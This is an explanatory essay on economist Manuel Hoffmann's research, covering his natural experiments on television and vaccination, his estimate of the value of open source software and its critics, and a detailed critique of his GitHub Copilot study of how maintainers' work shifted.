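# Manuel Hoffmann, economist of digital innovation

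## Who is Manuel Hoffmann, and how did he come to study software?

Manuel Hoffmann is an economist who studies open source software, whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on, and how artificial intelligence changes work. He is an assistant professor at the Paul Merage School of Business of the University of California, Irvine, and is affiliated with Stanford University. He was formerly a postdoctoral scholar at Harvard Business School, and people often still introduce him that way, but his website and his profile at IZA, a network of labor economists, both list the post in the past tense.

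People still associate Hoffmann with Harvard because his best-known research dates from there. He and two colleagues estimated that firms would have to spend a total of $8.8 trillion if each had to rewrite the open source software it uses. He and four others studied how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, changed the work of software developers. Before that, he was mostly a health economist.

### From Texas to Irvine

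Hoffmann received his doctorate in economics from Texas A&M University in May 2020, with Ragan Petrie as his adviser. *Demand and Welfare in Health Economics* (Hoffmann, 2020), his dissertation, contains three essays. He asked whether television harms viewers, whether a flu vaccination campaign at a bank kept employees healthy, and how private health insurance affects Australians who already have public coverage. None of the essays is about software. He wrote the Australian essay alone and the other two with coauthors, and those two did not appear in journals until 2026.

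After his doctorate, he worked on health at Stanford, then moved to Harvard. He was at Harvard by April 2023, the date of a draft of *Television, Health, and Happiness* (Chadi and Hoffmann, 2023). He was at Irvine by the end of May 2025, the date on the accepted manuscript of *Vaccines at Work* (Hoffmann, Mosquera and Chadi, 2025).

His Harvard post was at the Laboratory for Innovation Science, a research group in the business school's Digital, Data, and Design Institute. The institute opened in summer 2022 to do research that combines academic work with business practice, according to Harvard Business School's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Fellow, Digital, Data, and Design Institute*. Hoffmann also lists a Harvard teaching case (a text about a real company for students to discuss) on the growth of AGENTS.inc, an AI startup.

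In *Inside the research*, an interview on GitHub's blog, Hoffmann said that he had used Linux, the open source operating system, and programmed as a hobby before university, which makes his later turn to studying software seem less abrupt. He discovered economics at university and learned to use experiments and near-experiments because he wanted to know what causes what. He said he worked on labor and health during his doctorate and mainly on health at Stanford, and that at Harvard "the pendulum swung back a bit towards labor". The interviewer, Kevin Xu, was a coauthor of the Copilot study, so the setting was friendly, but the sequence fits the dates on Hoffmann's papers.

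### The method he brought with him

Hoffmann carried over a way of studying cause and effect from health to software. People who watch a lot of television report being less happy than people who watch little, but researchers cannot tell from a survey alone whether television makes people unhappy or unhappy people watch more of it. They could find out by handing out television sets at random. Where that is impossible, economists look for a natural experiment, in which a rule or an accident gives similar people different treatment. In *Television, health, and happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann (2026) quote a half-joking definition by the economists Glenn Harrison and John List, in which "policy makers, nature, or television game-show producers conspire" to produce the comparison, and add that all three seem to have been involved in their own case.

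They study West Germany in the late 1980s. The country had in effect banned commercial television until a Supreme Court ruling in 1981 opened the way for it. Cable spread slowly, and nobody could legally build new transmitters for commercial channels, so the only other option was the few unused frequencies on masts the state had built decades earlier for public television. In 1988 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave its spare frequencies to television companies, and the channel RTLplus got the strongest, a 200-kilowatt signal from the town of Wesel. Households within reach of the mast could then watch shows like *Knight Rider* with an ordinary antenna, while those in the east of the state could not.

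Hoffmann and Adrian Chadi, an economist now at the University of Southampton, calculated the reach of each signal across the country and linked this to the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people every year. Their main sample has about 20,000 observations from 1987 to 1989. Because they observed each person before and after the signal arrived, they could control for lasting differences between people in different regions.

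In counties that received the Wesel signal, people watched about 1.6 hours more television a week, on top of an average of about 20. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither their satisfaction with their health nor their number of doctor visits changed measurably.

The 0.29 is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered something, whether or not people use it. To estimate the effect of watching, Chadi and Hoffmann essentially divided the 0.29-point rise by the 1.59 extra weekly hours of viewing, which gives about 0.18 points per hour. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It holds only if the signal affected happiness through viewing alone.

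An effect of 0.18 points an hour is very large. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by between half a point and one point in the same survey, so one or two more hours of television a week would make up for a third of that loss or more. The effect may look so large partly because of how much extra viewing people reported. Television carried a stigma in Germany at the time, and Chadi and Hoffmann expect that people under-reported how much more they watched. If so, the 1.59 used as the divisor is too small and the effect per hour too big. The main comparison also relies on one mast, which reached about a tenth of the sample, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that made people in that area happier between 1987 and 1989. Chadi and Hoffmann report that the result holds in many checks, including some that widen the area to include weaker transmitters. It is safer to conclude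 that commercial television did these viewers no visible harm and probably pleased them. They had only a few channels before, so the finding may not apply to people who have hundreds.

The vaccine study was a planned experiment. A bank in Ecuador with more than 1,300 employees was preparing a flu vaccination campaign for November 2017 and let Hoffmann, Chadi and Roberto Mosquera, an economist at the Universidad de las Américas in Quito, vary the invitations. Because withholding a vaccine at random would have raised ethical problems, they varied how easy it was to get one. The medical team could not see everyone during the working week, so employees at the Quito headquarters were randomly assigned either a weekday appointment, in paid time, or a Saturday one. The employees did not know that they were in an experiment.

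Convenience mattered a great deal. Of those with a weekday appointment and a plain invitation, 22 percent got the vaccine, compared with 8 percent of those with a Saturday appointment. Adjusting for the branches outside Quito, where everybody had a weekday appointment, reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. Adding a sentence about protecting others, or about protecting oneself, to the email made no difference. A ten-point rise in the vaccinated share of a person's work unit raised that person's own chance of getting the vaccine by about eight points.

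None of this measurably reduced sick leave. About 27 percent of the Saturday group took at least one sick day during the flu season. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher in the weekday group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that, in the best case, the bank saved about $3 in sick pay for each additional employee it invited on a weekday, less than it spent on subsidizing the vaccine.

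That result is better evidence about the campaign than about the vaccine. A weekday appointment raised the vaccination rate by only about eight percentage points. Even if the vaccine had cut a person's risk of a sick day by ten points, the weekday group's risk would have been less than one point lower, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect. The authors acknowledge that they might have missed small effects, and they cannot rule out that the vaccine worked poorly that season. They also found signs that some employees felt safer than they were. In January 2018 the government urged anyone with flu symptoms to see a doctor, and employees in the weekday group went to the bank's doctor less often than the others. The authors describe this part of the analysis as partly exploratory.

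Hoffmann studied the bank's vaccination campaign with a method he later used in his software research, the regression discontinuity design. Employees who earned less than $750 a month paid $4.95 for the vaccine, and those who earned more paid $7.49. Employees just below and just above that cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them isolates the effect of the price. The comparison showed no effect of price on vaccination. In the Copilot study, the cutoff was the rank at which GitHub gave developers the tool for free.

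### Software as a subject for an economist

Most open source software costs nothing. Unpaid volunteers write much of it, and others write it on company time. Firms have reason to allow this because they save the cost of writing everything themselves and can give away software that makes their paid products more useful. For economists, open source software is a public good supplied by private parties, and it is hard to measure because there is no price to record.

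Open source work leaves unusually good records. Most of it happens on GitHub, a website owned by Microsoft, where each project has a repository that holds its code, history and discussions. Developers save each change to the code as a "commit", which includes the time and the author's email address. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which the project's maintainers, the developers with the right to change the code directly, review and accept or reject. Labor economists usually have to ask people what they do all day, but much of what developers do on GitHub is already in the public record.

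Hoffmann began studying software with researchers who already knew the field. Frank Nagle, then at Harvard Business School and now at MIT and the Linux Foundation, is a coauthor on all three of his main software papers and had already published on why firms and individuals contribute to open source. Sam Boysel, a postdoctoral fellow at the same Harvard laboratory, has used code histories, job advertisements and the links between software packages as economic data. Yanuo Zhou worked with Hoffmann and Nagle to estimate the value of open source software. Sida Peng of Microsoft and Kevin Xu of GitHub are coauthors of the Copilot study, so two of its five authors worked for the companies behind the product. The study depends on GitHub's internal ranking of developers, which outsiders cannot see.

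In *Labor Competition and Open Innovation*, the least known of the three papers and the closest to labor economics, Boysel, Hoffmann and Nagle (2024) asked whether firms contribute more to open source when they have to compete harder for workers. GitHub matched commits to employers through email addresses, which gave them monthly records for 19,303 American firms from January 2016 to June 2023. They measured competition from a database that covers roughly 70 percent of online job advertisements in the United States. For each job title in each metropolitan area, they squared every employer's share of the vacancies, added up the squares and took the inverse, so four employers with equal shares give a score of 4 and a single dominant one gives a score close to 1. A firm's own score is the average over the markets it hires in, weighted by how much it hires in each. Contributions rose with competition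 up to about the 58th percentile of firms and then fell. They worried that the cause might run the other way, since a firm may use open source work to attract applicants and so change the competition it faces. They therefore repeated the analysis with competition measured across whole regions or whole occupations, which no single firm can move much, and found the same rise and fall. Their explanation is that firms in the middle offer open source work as a perk to programmers, while those under the heaviest competition lose staff too quickly or have too little money to spare. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the paper does not test it and says the mechanisms still need study.

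## What is open source software worth?

Economists usually measure the value of a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Because open source software is usually free, this method values it at zero, however useful it is. The quantity is also hard to establish, because nobody has to report using the code. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou tried to estimate both a price and a quantity in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper from January 2024.

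Earlier researchers had mostly estimated either what open source software would cost to replace or how widely people used it, but not both. *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars* (Villa, 2024) cites an estimate that Debian, a complete operating system built on Linux, would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion to replicate in 2000, but nobody knew how widely people used it. Web servers, the programs that send pages to a visitor's browser, were an exception because researchers can detect them over the internet. *Public property as an economic factor* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites American estimates of $2 billion for the Apache web server in 2012 and $4.5 billion for Apache and its rival nginx together in 2018. But web servers are only a small part of open source software.

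### From lines of code to dollars

Hoffmann and his coauthors used the cost of writing the software again in place of a price. They counted the lines of code in each package, a unit of software that other programs can build on. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that they then applied COCOMO II, a software engineering model that uses a program's length to estimate how many hours of work it would take to write. They multiplied the hours by programmers' wages. The wages came from Salary Expert, a pay database, according to Gaskell's *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, and covered the 30 countries with the most GitHub users, according to heise online's *Harvard study*.

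To estimate the quantity, Hoffmann and his coauthors combined two datasets. Census II, which the Linux Foundation and Hoffmann's laboratory at Harvard released in 2022, records the open source packages inside the products that firms sell. BuiltWith, a commercial service, scans nearly nine million websites and identifies the software they run on. Only 18 packages appear in both datasets, so they could add the two with little risk of double counting.

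"The Value of Open Source Software," which Hoffmann coauthored, estimates two values for widely used open source packages. The supply-side value, the cost of rewriting the packages once, is $4.15 billion. The demand-side value, the cost if every firm that uses a package had to rewrite it for itself, is $8.8 trillion.

The supply-side and demand-side values assume the same code and wages, but the first counts the cost of rewriting the code once, and the second counts that cost for every firm that uses it. Suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 firms use it. Its supply-side value is $1 million, and its demand-side value is $2 billion. In the paper, the demand-side value is about 2,100 times the supply-side value, so about 2,100 firms use the average dollar's worth of code in the data.

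The best-known result, that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, follows from the $8.8 trillion estimate. Worldwide spending on software was about $3.4 trillion in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion brings it to $12.2 trillion, about 3.6 times as much, which "The Value of Open Source Software" gives as 3.5. The paper's wording is "3.5 times more", but the extra spending is only about 2.6 times the original amount.

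A bigger problem is that the sum adds one year's spending, $3.4 trillion, to the one-time cost of replacing code that developers wrote over many years, $8.8 trillion. If firms spread the rebuilding over ten years, they would spend about 1.3 times as much per year as they did in 2020, not counting maintenance.

About 3,000 people, or 5 percent of the developers in the data, wrote the code that accounts for 96 percent of the demand-side value and 93 percent of the supply-side value. The authors explain that these people contribute to many repositories, not just to a few very valuable ones.

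### Would every firm really rebuild it?

The most serious objection came nine days after the paper, from Chad Whitacre, who then ran the open source program at the software company Sentry. He accepted the supply-side figure within its limits but rejected the other two. Whitacre (2024) argues in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* that a firm can build software, buy it or borrow it, and that using open source is borrowing. Without open source, a firm could still build or buy, but the $8.8 trillion figure assumes that every firm would build.

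In a forum post, Whitacre gave the example of curl, a free tool for transferring data that probably tens of thousands of companies use. Without open source, each of those companies could write its own curl, or one company could write it and sell it to the rest. He thought the second was obviously more realistic.

The authors had considered this case in an appendix, where a single firm rewrites each package and charges for it. By Whitacre's reading, the value is then about $177 million, roughly 1/50,000 of $8.8 trillion. That would add about 0.005 percent to the world's software spending of $3.4 trillion. He asked the authors to justify their main method or replace it with the one in the appendix.

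Whitacre is right that firms would mostly buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) explains that buying software has usually been cheaper than building it because a vendor can spread the cost of a program over all its customers. But the $177 million is hard to believe too. By the paper's own estimate, writing the packages even once would cost $4.15 billion. Vendors who took in $177 million would recover about 4 percent of that, and at $177 million a year they would need more than two decades to break even. They would have to charge more, and a vendor without close competitors could charge a lot more. If vendors replaced all of these packages, the bill would probably fall between $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion, and the paper gives little help in narrowing that range.

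Hoffmann and his co-authors do not seem to have replied in public. Whitacre wrote that Nagle had not responded on social media and that Hoffmann had followed Whitacre's account, after which Whitacre emailed all three. The nearest thing to an answer is a sentence Whitacre quotes from the appendix, where they say they put more weight on labor costs because they lacked the data for the other approach. Nagle (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in the September 2025 version of his CV, where he marked several of his other papers, but not this one, as under consideration at journals.

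The $8.8 trillion makes most sense as an upper limit on what these firms would lose if the packages disappeared, assuming the cost estimates are right. A firm that lost a free package would choose the cheapest of three options: building a replacement, buying one or doing without. It would never lose more than the cost of building, and would often lose much less, so the figure is not a forecast of what firms would spend.

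This value is also not money that developers could have earned. In *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, Gaynor distinguishes the value software creates from what its makers could charge. If a project tried to charge a high price, someone could copy the code and carry on with a free version. He also thinks much of the value exists only because the price is zero, since even a one-cent charge would require a payment system and, for many customers, a formal supplier agreement.

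Hoffmann himself has described the figure more loosely. In his 2025 article, the $8.8 trillion is what firms would have to spend to "buy or develop" the software themselves. That would be the cost of the cheaper option, which Whitacre had asked for and the main calculation leaves out. Others have used the estimates even more loosely. *Advancing Digital Government* (2025) cites the 3.5 figure in support of the savings that public bodies can make by sharing software. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025) describes the total as a combination of time saved and company profits, although the calculation includes no profits.

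AI may weaken Whitacre's objection and also shrink the $8.8 trillion estimate. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI coding agents. They caution that nobody has measured how much spending this displaced. If it becomes common for firms to build their own software, the paper's thought experiment will be more realistic than it was in 2024. But each rebuild will also need less paid labor, so the same method would give the same code a lower value, even if firms relied on it just as much.

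### What the estimate leaves out

The data do not include operating systems, so Linux is missing. Villa adds that web browsers seem to be missing too, and concludes that the total is almost certainly too small. The gap is large even on the supply side, since the old estimate for Debian alone is between a quarter and a half of the $4.15 billion. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2024) republished gives a different reason for a higher number. Competition from free software holds down commercial vendors' prices, and the paper does not count what their customers save.

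The cost model, COCOMO, does not account for maintenance or a project's history, which *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) lists as a weakness. Firms that had written their own software would have to keep fixing it, so this omission also makes the estimate too low. But a firm that uses a small part of a large package would not need to rewrite all of it, which makes the estimate too high.

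The result also depends heavily on one programming language, Go. According to heise online, rewriting the Go packages once would cost $803 million, only slightly more than the $758 million for JavaScript. But on the demand side, Go accounts for more than $5 trillion, over four times as much as JavaScript. Without Go, the $8.8 trillion would fall below $3.8 trillion. Whitacre noticed that Go was not among GitHub's ten most used languages and could find no open data to investigate with. Gaynor distrusts such estimates for this reason, though he puts Go's share at 90 percent. That cannot be right if, as Hoffmann writes, Go and the five other main languages together make up 84 percent. The study's own range is also wide, at $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion according to *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

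The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software and hosts many open source projects, sponsored the research. Nagle's CV lists four grants from the foundation between 2018 and 2024, together worth about $1.66 million and all shared with his Harvard colleague Karim Lakhani. He has since become the foundation's chief economist. There is no sign that the sponsor influenced the result, and the paper does include the much smaller figure. But that figure is in an appendix and not in the abstract, and the foundation benefits when people quote the larger one.

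### Other estimates

Researchers who ask different questions get very different estimates. Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub*, also worked from lines of code, but they estimated annual US investment in open source, which they put at $36.2 billion for 2019. That is almost nine times Hoffmann's supply-side value for the whole world, mainly because they started from more than 7.75 million repositories, while he and his coauthors valued only widely used packages. OpenForum Europe's *Open Source Impact Study* (2021) estimated open source's contribution to the European Union's GDP at €65 billion to €95 billion.

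A newer estimate comes closer to what Whitacre wanted. Sam Boysel, Hoffmann's coauthor from Harvard, now works at the Linux Foundation. Boysel and Lawson (2026), in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, define the value of open source to a user as the cost of the next best alternative, either buying a product or developing one. They surveyed 567 people at organizations of many kinds. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports from the survey that an organization would spend $3.5 million on buying or writing software if open source did not exist. At that rate, it would take about 2.5 million organizations to reach $8.8 trillion. The respondents were guessing about a hypothetical situation, but they could consider buying software as well as writing it.

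Nagle has also begun to estimate the value of open AI models, which anyone can download and run. In GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025), an interview with George Washington University's open source office, he said companies could save about $25 billion by switching to open models that are better and cheaper than the closed ones they use.

### Should firms give something back?

Hoffmann uses the estimate to argue that firms should help create and maintain the software they use. He compares open source to the medieval commons, the meadows and forests that farmers shared. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in the 1960s that commons fail because each user pursues his own advantage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can manage shared property well under the right conditions, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Hoffmann wants firms to act like Ostrom's communities, and tells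 them that contributing costs a fraction of what they would pay if open source did not exist.

Unlike grass in a shared pasture, open source software isn't used up when firms copy it, but the time and patience of the people who maintain it can run out. This is a real danger because so much of the code comes from about 3,000 developers. Gaskell quotes the researchers' warning to company boards that one person "getting run over by a bus" could bring down a whole company.

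Still, a large total does not give any single firm a reason to contribute, because a firm that contributes nothing gets the same software as one that contributes a lot. Hoffmann's advice therefore needs evidence that contributors get something extra. Nagle told SiliconANGLE that, in his earlier research, firms that gave back got up to twice as much productivity out of open source as firms that only used it. In Boysel and Lawson's survey, organizations reported $3.60 in benefits for every dollar they spent on contributing code and $2.40 for every dollar they gave. These are the respondents' own estimates, and 72 percent of their organizations already contribute, so the respondents may be unusually keen on contributing.

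Hoffmann also calls for more support from society, and there is some evidence on what public money achieves. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026), who works for the agency that runs Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, studied four projects that received money from the fund, including curl. She compared each with a weighted mix of similar projects that it had not funded. The funded projects had more commits, pull requests and newly reported issues, but she found no significant change in the number of contributors, releases or resolved issues. The money seems to have bought more work from existing contributors without bringing in new ones.

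## How did GitHub Copilot change what developers do?

Both money and better tools can help the small group of developers who write most of the widely used open source code. Maintainers of popular projects sort bug reports, answer questions and review other people's changes, although many would rather write code. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) asked whether GitHub Copilot moved maintainers' work back toward coding. They found that when maintainers had free access to Copilot, coding made up more of their activity and project management much less. The shift went in the same direction in all their checks, but it is probably too large for Copilot alone to explain.

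The newest version of the paper is from April 2025. In May 2026, Hoffmann's website still listed it as a paper that the journal *Management Science* had asked the authors to revise, not as accepted.

### A secret ranking

In 2022, Copilot ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and completed code as the developer typed. A developer could write the first line of a function, and Copilot would suggest the rest. It had no chat window. GitHub began testing it in June 2021 and put it on sale on June 21, 2022, for $10 a month after a free trial. It was free for students and maintainers of top open source projects.

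GitHub ranked projects by a formula it keeps secret to decide which maintainers qualified for free Copilot. A developer's rank in the study is the best rank any of their projects had received so far. Developers on the qualifying side of a cut-off could use Copilot free for a year, after which GitHub checked again whether they qualified. Hoffmann and his co-authors shifted the ranking so that the cut-off is zero and negative ranks qualify, to avoid revealing details of the program. Developers knew neither their rank nor the cut-off, and could find out whether they qualified only by applying, so they had little chance to influence which side of the cut-off they were on.

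A simple comparison of Copilot users with everyone else would mislead, because keen or skilled programmers may be more likely to try it. The authors therefore compared maintainers just on either side of the cut-off, with the same regression discontinuity design that Hoffmann had used for vaccine prices in Ecuador. The equation is:

Activity = β₀ + β₁ × Eligible + β₂ × Ranking + β₃ × (Eligible × Ranking) + ε

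Activity is one developer's work in one week. Eligible equals 1 if the developer's rank is below zero and 0 otherwise. β₀ is average activity just on the paying side of the cut-off. β₂ and β₃ let activity rise or fall with rank along a separate straight line on each side. β₁ is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off, and ε is everything the equation leaves out. The regression uses only ranks within 100 of the cut-off. β₁ is an intent-to-treat effect, so it covers all eligible developers in that range, including the large majority who never used Copilot.

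The full data cover 187,489 developers. Of these, 50,032 are "top developers", who maintained a ranked project and had not used Copilot during the test phase. The estimates use far fewer people (4,268 for the main adoption estimates) because most developers rank too far from the cut-off.

Only 16 percent of the top developers used Copilot in its first year on sale. The study involved no survey and does not measure productivity, so a newsletter from MIT Sloan (2026) was wrong to describe it as a survey of 187,000 Copilot users who had become more productive.

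### More code, less management

Hoffmann and colleagues sorted the actions that GitHub records into groups. Coding consists of pushes (uploads of saved changes), new repositories, pull requests and forks (copies of a project that a developer can change freely). Project management consists mostly of handling issues (the bug reports and requests that people post) and reviewing pull requests. The rest is comments, reactions and stars (GitHub's bookmarks). For each week, they divided a developer's coding actions to date by all of that developer's actions to date, and did the same for project management.

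| Outcome | Just on the paying side | Change with free access |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used Copilot | 10.0% | +6.1 points |
| Days of Copilot use in the year | 2.1 | +6.9 |
| Coding, share of actions | 43.4% | +5.4 points |
| Project management, share of actions | 40.2% | −10.0 points |
| Other, share of actions | 16.8% | +5.6 points |
| Collaborators | 21.8 | −17.3 |
| Programming languages | 9.2 | +1.8 |

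These figures are shares of actions, not hours, although Nagle said in a television interview that coders had "massively shifted the amount of time they allocated to coding". They also do not measure output, since a push counts once whether it contains one line or a thousand.

Coding's share grew by about half as much as project management's share shrank. Most of the difference went to stars, GitHub's bookmarks, whose share rose from 3.5 to 8 percent. It isn't obvious why a code completion tool would more than double bookmarking. The changes in the three shares should also cancel out, but they add up to one percentage point, which the paper does not explain.

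Hoffmann and his coauthors model a developer who divides limited capacity between core work (coding) and management. AI makes coding easier, so the developer does more of it. Management then shrinks if the two activities are substitutes (an elasticity of substitution above 1) and grows if they are complements (below 1). The researchers conclude that they are substitutes because management's share fell. But with only two activities, management's share falls whenever coding's share rises, whatever the elasticity. The appendix has better evidence, because it reports that eligible developers made 94 more coding actions and 68 fewer management actions than the others. These must be running totals, since developers near the cut-off averaged only 17 actions a week.

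Most of the extra coding came from pushes, which maintainers can make to their own projects without asking anyone. Forks and pull requests, which developers need when they contribute to other people's projects, fell slightly. Eligible developers also asked for fewer reviews, reviewed fewer pull requests and worked in projects with far fewer people, though they closed more issues. Hoffmann and his co-authors infer that developers turned to Copilot for help they would once have asked colleagues for. This is possible, but they could not see how anyone used Copilot, and without a chat window it could not answer a question about a bug report. The drop in reviews by these maintainers also does not mean that projects need less reviewing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review became a bottleneck at firms that adopted AI agents.

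Eligible developers engaged with about 15 more repositories that were new to them, and slightly less with ones they already knew. Hoffmann and his coauthors call this exploration. They do not define engagement, so some of the exploration may be bookmarking if starring a repository counts.

The effects were larger for developers whom the paper classifies as less able. Among those with newer GitHub accounts, coding rose by 11.2 points and project management fell by 16, compared with 2.5 and 6.7 points among those with older accounts. The effects were also larger for developers with fewer followers, fewer GitHub achievement badges or a smaller share of their project's commits. These measures reflect experience and standing more than ability, and everyone in the sample maintained a fairly prominent project. The paper does not report how many developers in each group took up Copilot, so the less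 experienced may have used it more.

The paper also reports that eligible projects had 1.1 fewer critical vulnerabilities, a fall of 14 percent from a baseline of 7.8. Hoffmann and his colleagues emphasize a larger figure, 34 percent, which comes from a version that adjusts for developers' characteristics. In that version the fall is 1.4, but from a baseline of only 4.2. Both counts include only flaws that someone has found and reported. They give no sign that Copilot made projects less secure, but they are weak evidence that it made them safer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI and Distributed Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), also reported that issues stayed open about 44 fewer days at eligible projects. The 2025 version leaves this out.

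The shift in work peaked in the third quarter after Copilot went on sale, at about 10 percent of the baseline for coding and 27 percent for project management, then fell to about 2.5 and 8 percent. Hoffmann and his coauthors call the effects stable over two years. They link the decline to GitHub's check on eligibility after the first year, but it had already begun in the fourth quarter.

The shares are running totals, so the fading is more serious than it looks. If developers were equally active in every quarter, a 10 percent excess over three quarters would equal 30 percent of one quarter's coding, but a 2.5 percent excess over eight quarters would equal only 20 percent. Coding would then have made up a slightly smaller share of eligible developers' work than of the others' after the third quarter. Alternatively, the mix of developers in the comparison may have changed, which could also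 explain why the estimate for the whole first year, 12.4 percent of the baseline, is higher than the figure for its best quarter.

### The $468 million estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues also put a dollar value on the new programming languages. They weighted each language by the median salary of developers who use it, taken from a 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Free access moved developers toward languages with salaries 1.4 percent higher, or $1,683 a year on a base of $119,371. The researchers subtracted $120 for a year of Copilot and multiplied the remaining $1,563 by about 300,000 eligible maintainers to get roughly $468 million a year.

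This calculation assumes that a developer who comes into contact with a programming language could earn what its regular users earn. Nobody observed the developers' actual pay, and salaries differ between languages partly because their users differ in experience and location. The calculation also counts the price of Copilot for every maintainer, although the $1,683 is an average over a group in which few used it. If only the extra users benefited, each would have gained more than $27,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the base salary.

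The authors call the figure a rough calculation and acknowledge that it ignores wider effects on the labor market, such as wages for work in a programming language falling as more people learn it. They still believe the figure is much too low because it omits any gain in productivity. But the study provides no evidence on how large that gain was, and the part they did count is doubtful.

### Could Copilot have done all this?

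The same division raises a problem for the main results. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by 6.1 points. If Copilot changed only the work of these extra users, they must account for the whole 10-point fall in the average share of project management. Dividing 10 by 0.061 gives a fall of about 164 points per extra user, but a share that starts at 40 percent cannot fall by more than 40 points. Coding would have to rise by about 88 points from 43 percent, which would take it above 100 percent. Each extra user would also have lost about 280 collaborators, when the average developer had 22.

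Hoffmann and his coauthors do not report this check. They write that the effects for people who used Copilot because it was free are in the same direction and "substantially higher", but the appendix has no table of them.

One possible explanation is that people who would have used Copilot anyway used it more once it was free. This probably happened, since average use rose from about two days to nine. But only about 16 percent of eligible developers near the cut-off ever used Copilot. Even if all of them had given up project management, its average share would have fallen by only about 6.5 points, assuming they started at the average.

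The division could also be distorted because its two figures count developers differently. The adoption figure counts each developer once, while the results on work count every week, so developers who appear in more weeks have more influence on those results. If those developers took up Copilot more often, 164 is too high. Yet the weekly data show very light use, about one day every five or six weeks for the average eligible developer. Hoffmann and his coauthors note that they missed use through company licenses, but they give no reason why those licenses would be more common on the free side of the cut-off.

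Copilot may also have affected people who did not use it. If one maintainer asks for fewer reviews, colleagues on the same project have fewer to do. Such spillovers could make the average effect larger than the users' own changes, and they are plausible for project management because it mostly involves other people. But for spillovers to explain the drop, a few light users would have had to cut everyone's management share by a quarter. Spillovers also would not explain the extra stars.

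Developers on the two sides of the cut-off may also have differed in more than free access. The authors found no significant jump at the cut-off in account age, followers, badges or developers' share of their project's commits, and no sign of developers bunching on the free side. But in the weekly data, eligible developers had 1.8 more badges than the others, from a baseline of 6.2, and their share of commits was 7.6 percentage points higher, from a baseline of about 10 percent. The authors take these differences as signs that Copilot did not harm quality, but they are so large that they look more like differences between the groups than effects of Copilot.

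The authors' other methods give smaller estimates:

- With the narrowest window around the cut-off, coding rises by 2.3 points and project management falls by 5.1.
- When they compare how each group changed from the year before Copilot went on sale to the year after, coding rises by 3.2 points and project management falls by 3.3.
- When they compare students, who got Copilot free, with similar users who did not, coding rises by 1.0 point and project management falls by 1.3.

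The before-and-after comparison is the most informative of these for maintainers, because it removes lasting differences between the groups. The estimated fall in project management is two-thirds smaller in this comparison, as one would expect if much of the gap had existed before Copilot went on sale, though the sample also differs somewhat. Even a fall of 3.3 points would be too large if adoption rose by the same 6.1 points, since each extra user's share would have to fall by 54 points from a start of 23 percent. The student estimates are more believable in size, but that sample excludes maintainers, and students' work may have been changing for other reasons.

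The results also look more precise than they are. The standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is only 0.2 points for both coding and project management. The paper uses "robust" standard errors, which allow some observations to be noisier than others, but does not mention clustering, the usual adjustment when the same person appears many times. Developers near the cut-off appear in about 39 weeks each, and a running share hardly changes from week to week. If each developer's 39 observations held no more information than one, the standard error would be about six times larger, or 1.2 points.

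Clustering standard errors by developer may not be enough, because GitHub ranked projects, and people who maintain the same project often share a rank. There are only 201 distinct ranks in the window. Accounting for this, the main estimates would still be clearly different from zero, but some of the smaller ones might not be.

Hoffmann and his coauthors acknowledge that they could not see the code or how developers used Copilot, and that they observed only public repositories. About 45 percent of Copilot use came in weeks when the developer had no public activity. They suggest doubling their estimates to cover private work, if developers behave the same way there. Doubling would make sense for the number of actions, but not for shares, because the same behavior would change them by the same amount. They also found similar effects among developers who used a company email address, and take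 this as a sign that the results hold inside firms. This evidence is limited because it also covers only public work.

GitHub employed one of the paper's authors and, as the paper discloses, gave the project financial and administrative support. Harvard Business School also funded part of the project. Outside researchers cannot recalculate the standard errors or check whether anything else changed at the cut-off without GitHub's ranking and its records of who used Copilot.

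## What does he expect AI to do to work, and does later evidence agree?

Hoffmann seems to have set out his expectations most fully in an interview with GitHub. He was still at Harvard and the Copilot paper was new, which suggests late 2024 or early 2025. He predicted that people will do more of whatever AI makes easier, as they did with coding when they had Copilot. He would not guess which activities will be next, because AI has so many uses. He expects many tools that each favor a different kind of work, and thinks employees, managers and policymakers will have to decide which kinds they want more of.

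This is ordinary economics, since people usually do more of something when it gets easier. It leaves open whether the extra activity is useful and whether anyone loses a job because of it.

His other, bolder prediction is that the largest gains from AI may still be to come, once people know how to reorganize work around it. He compares this to the electrification of factories, an analogy he took from Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Goldfarb's colleagues. Factories once arranged their machines around a giant steam engine in the middle of the floor. Electric motors made that unnecessary, and productivity rose when people found better arrangements.

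Hoffmann also described using Copilot himself to program experiments in JavaScript. He found that it sped up the work and prevented some mistakes, as long as he did not follow it blindly. But he thought only people could decide what they needed a program to do.

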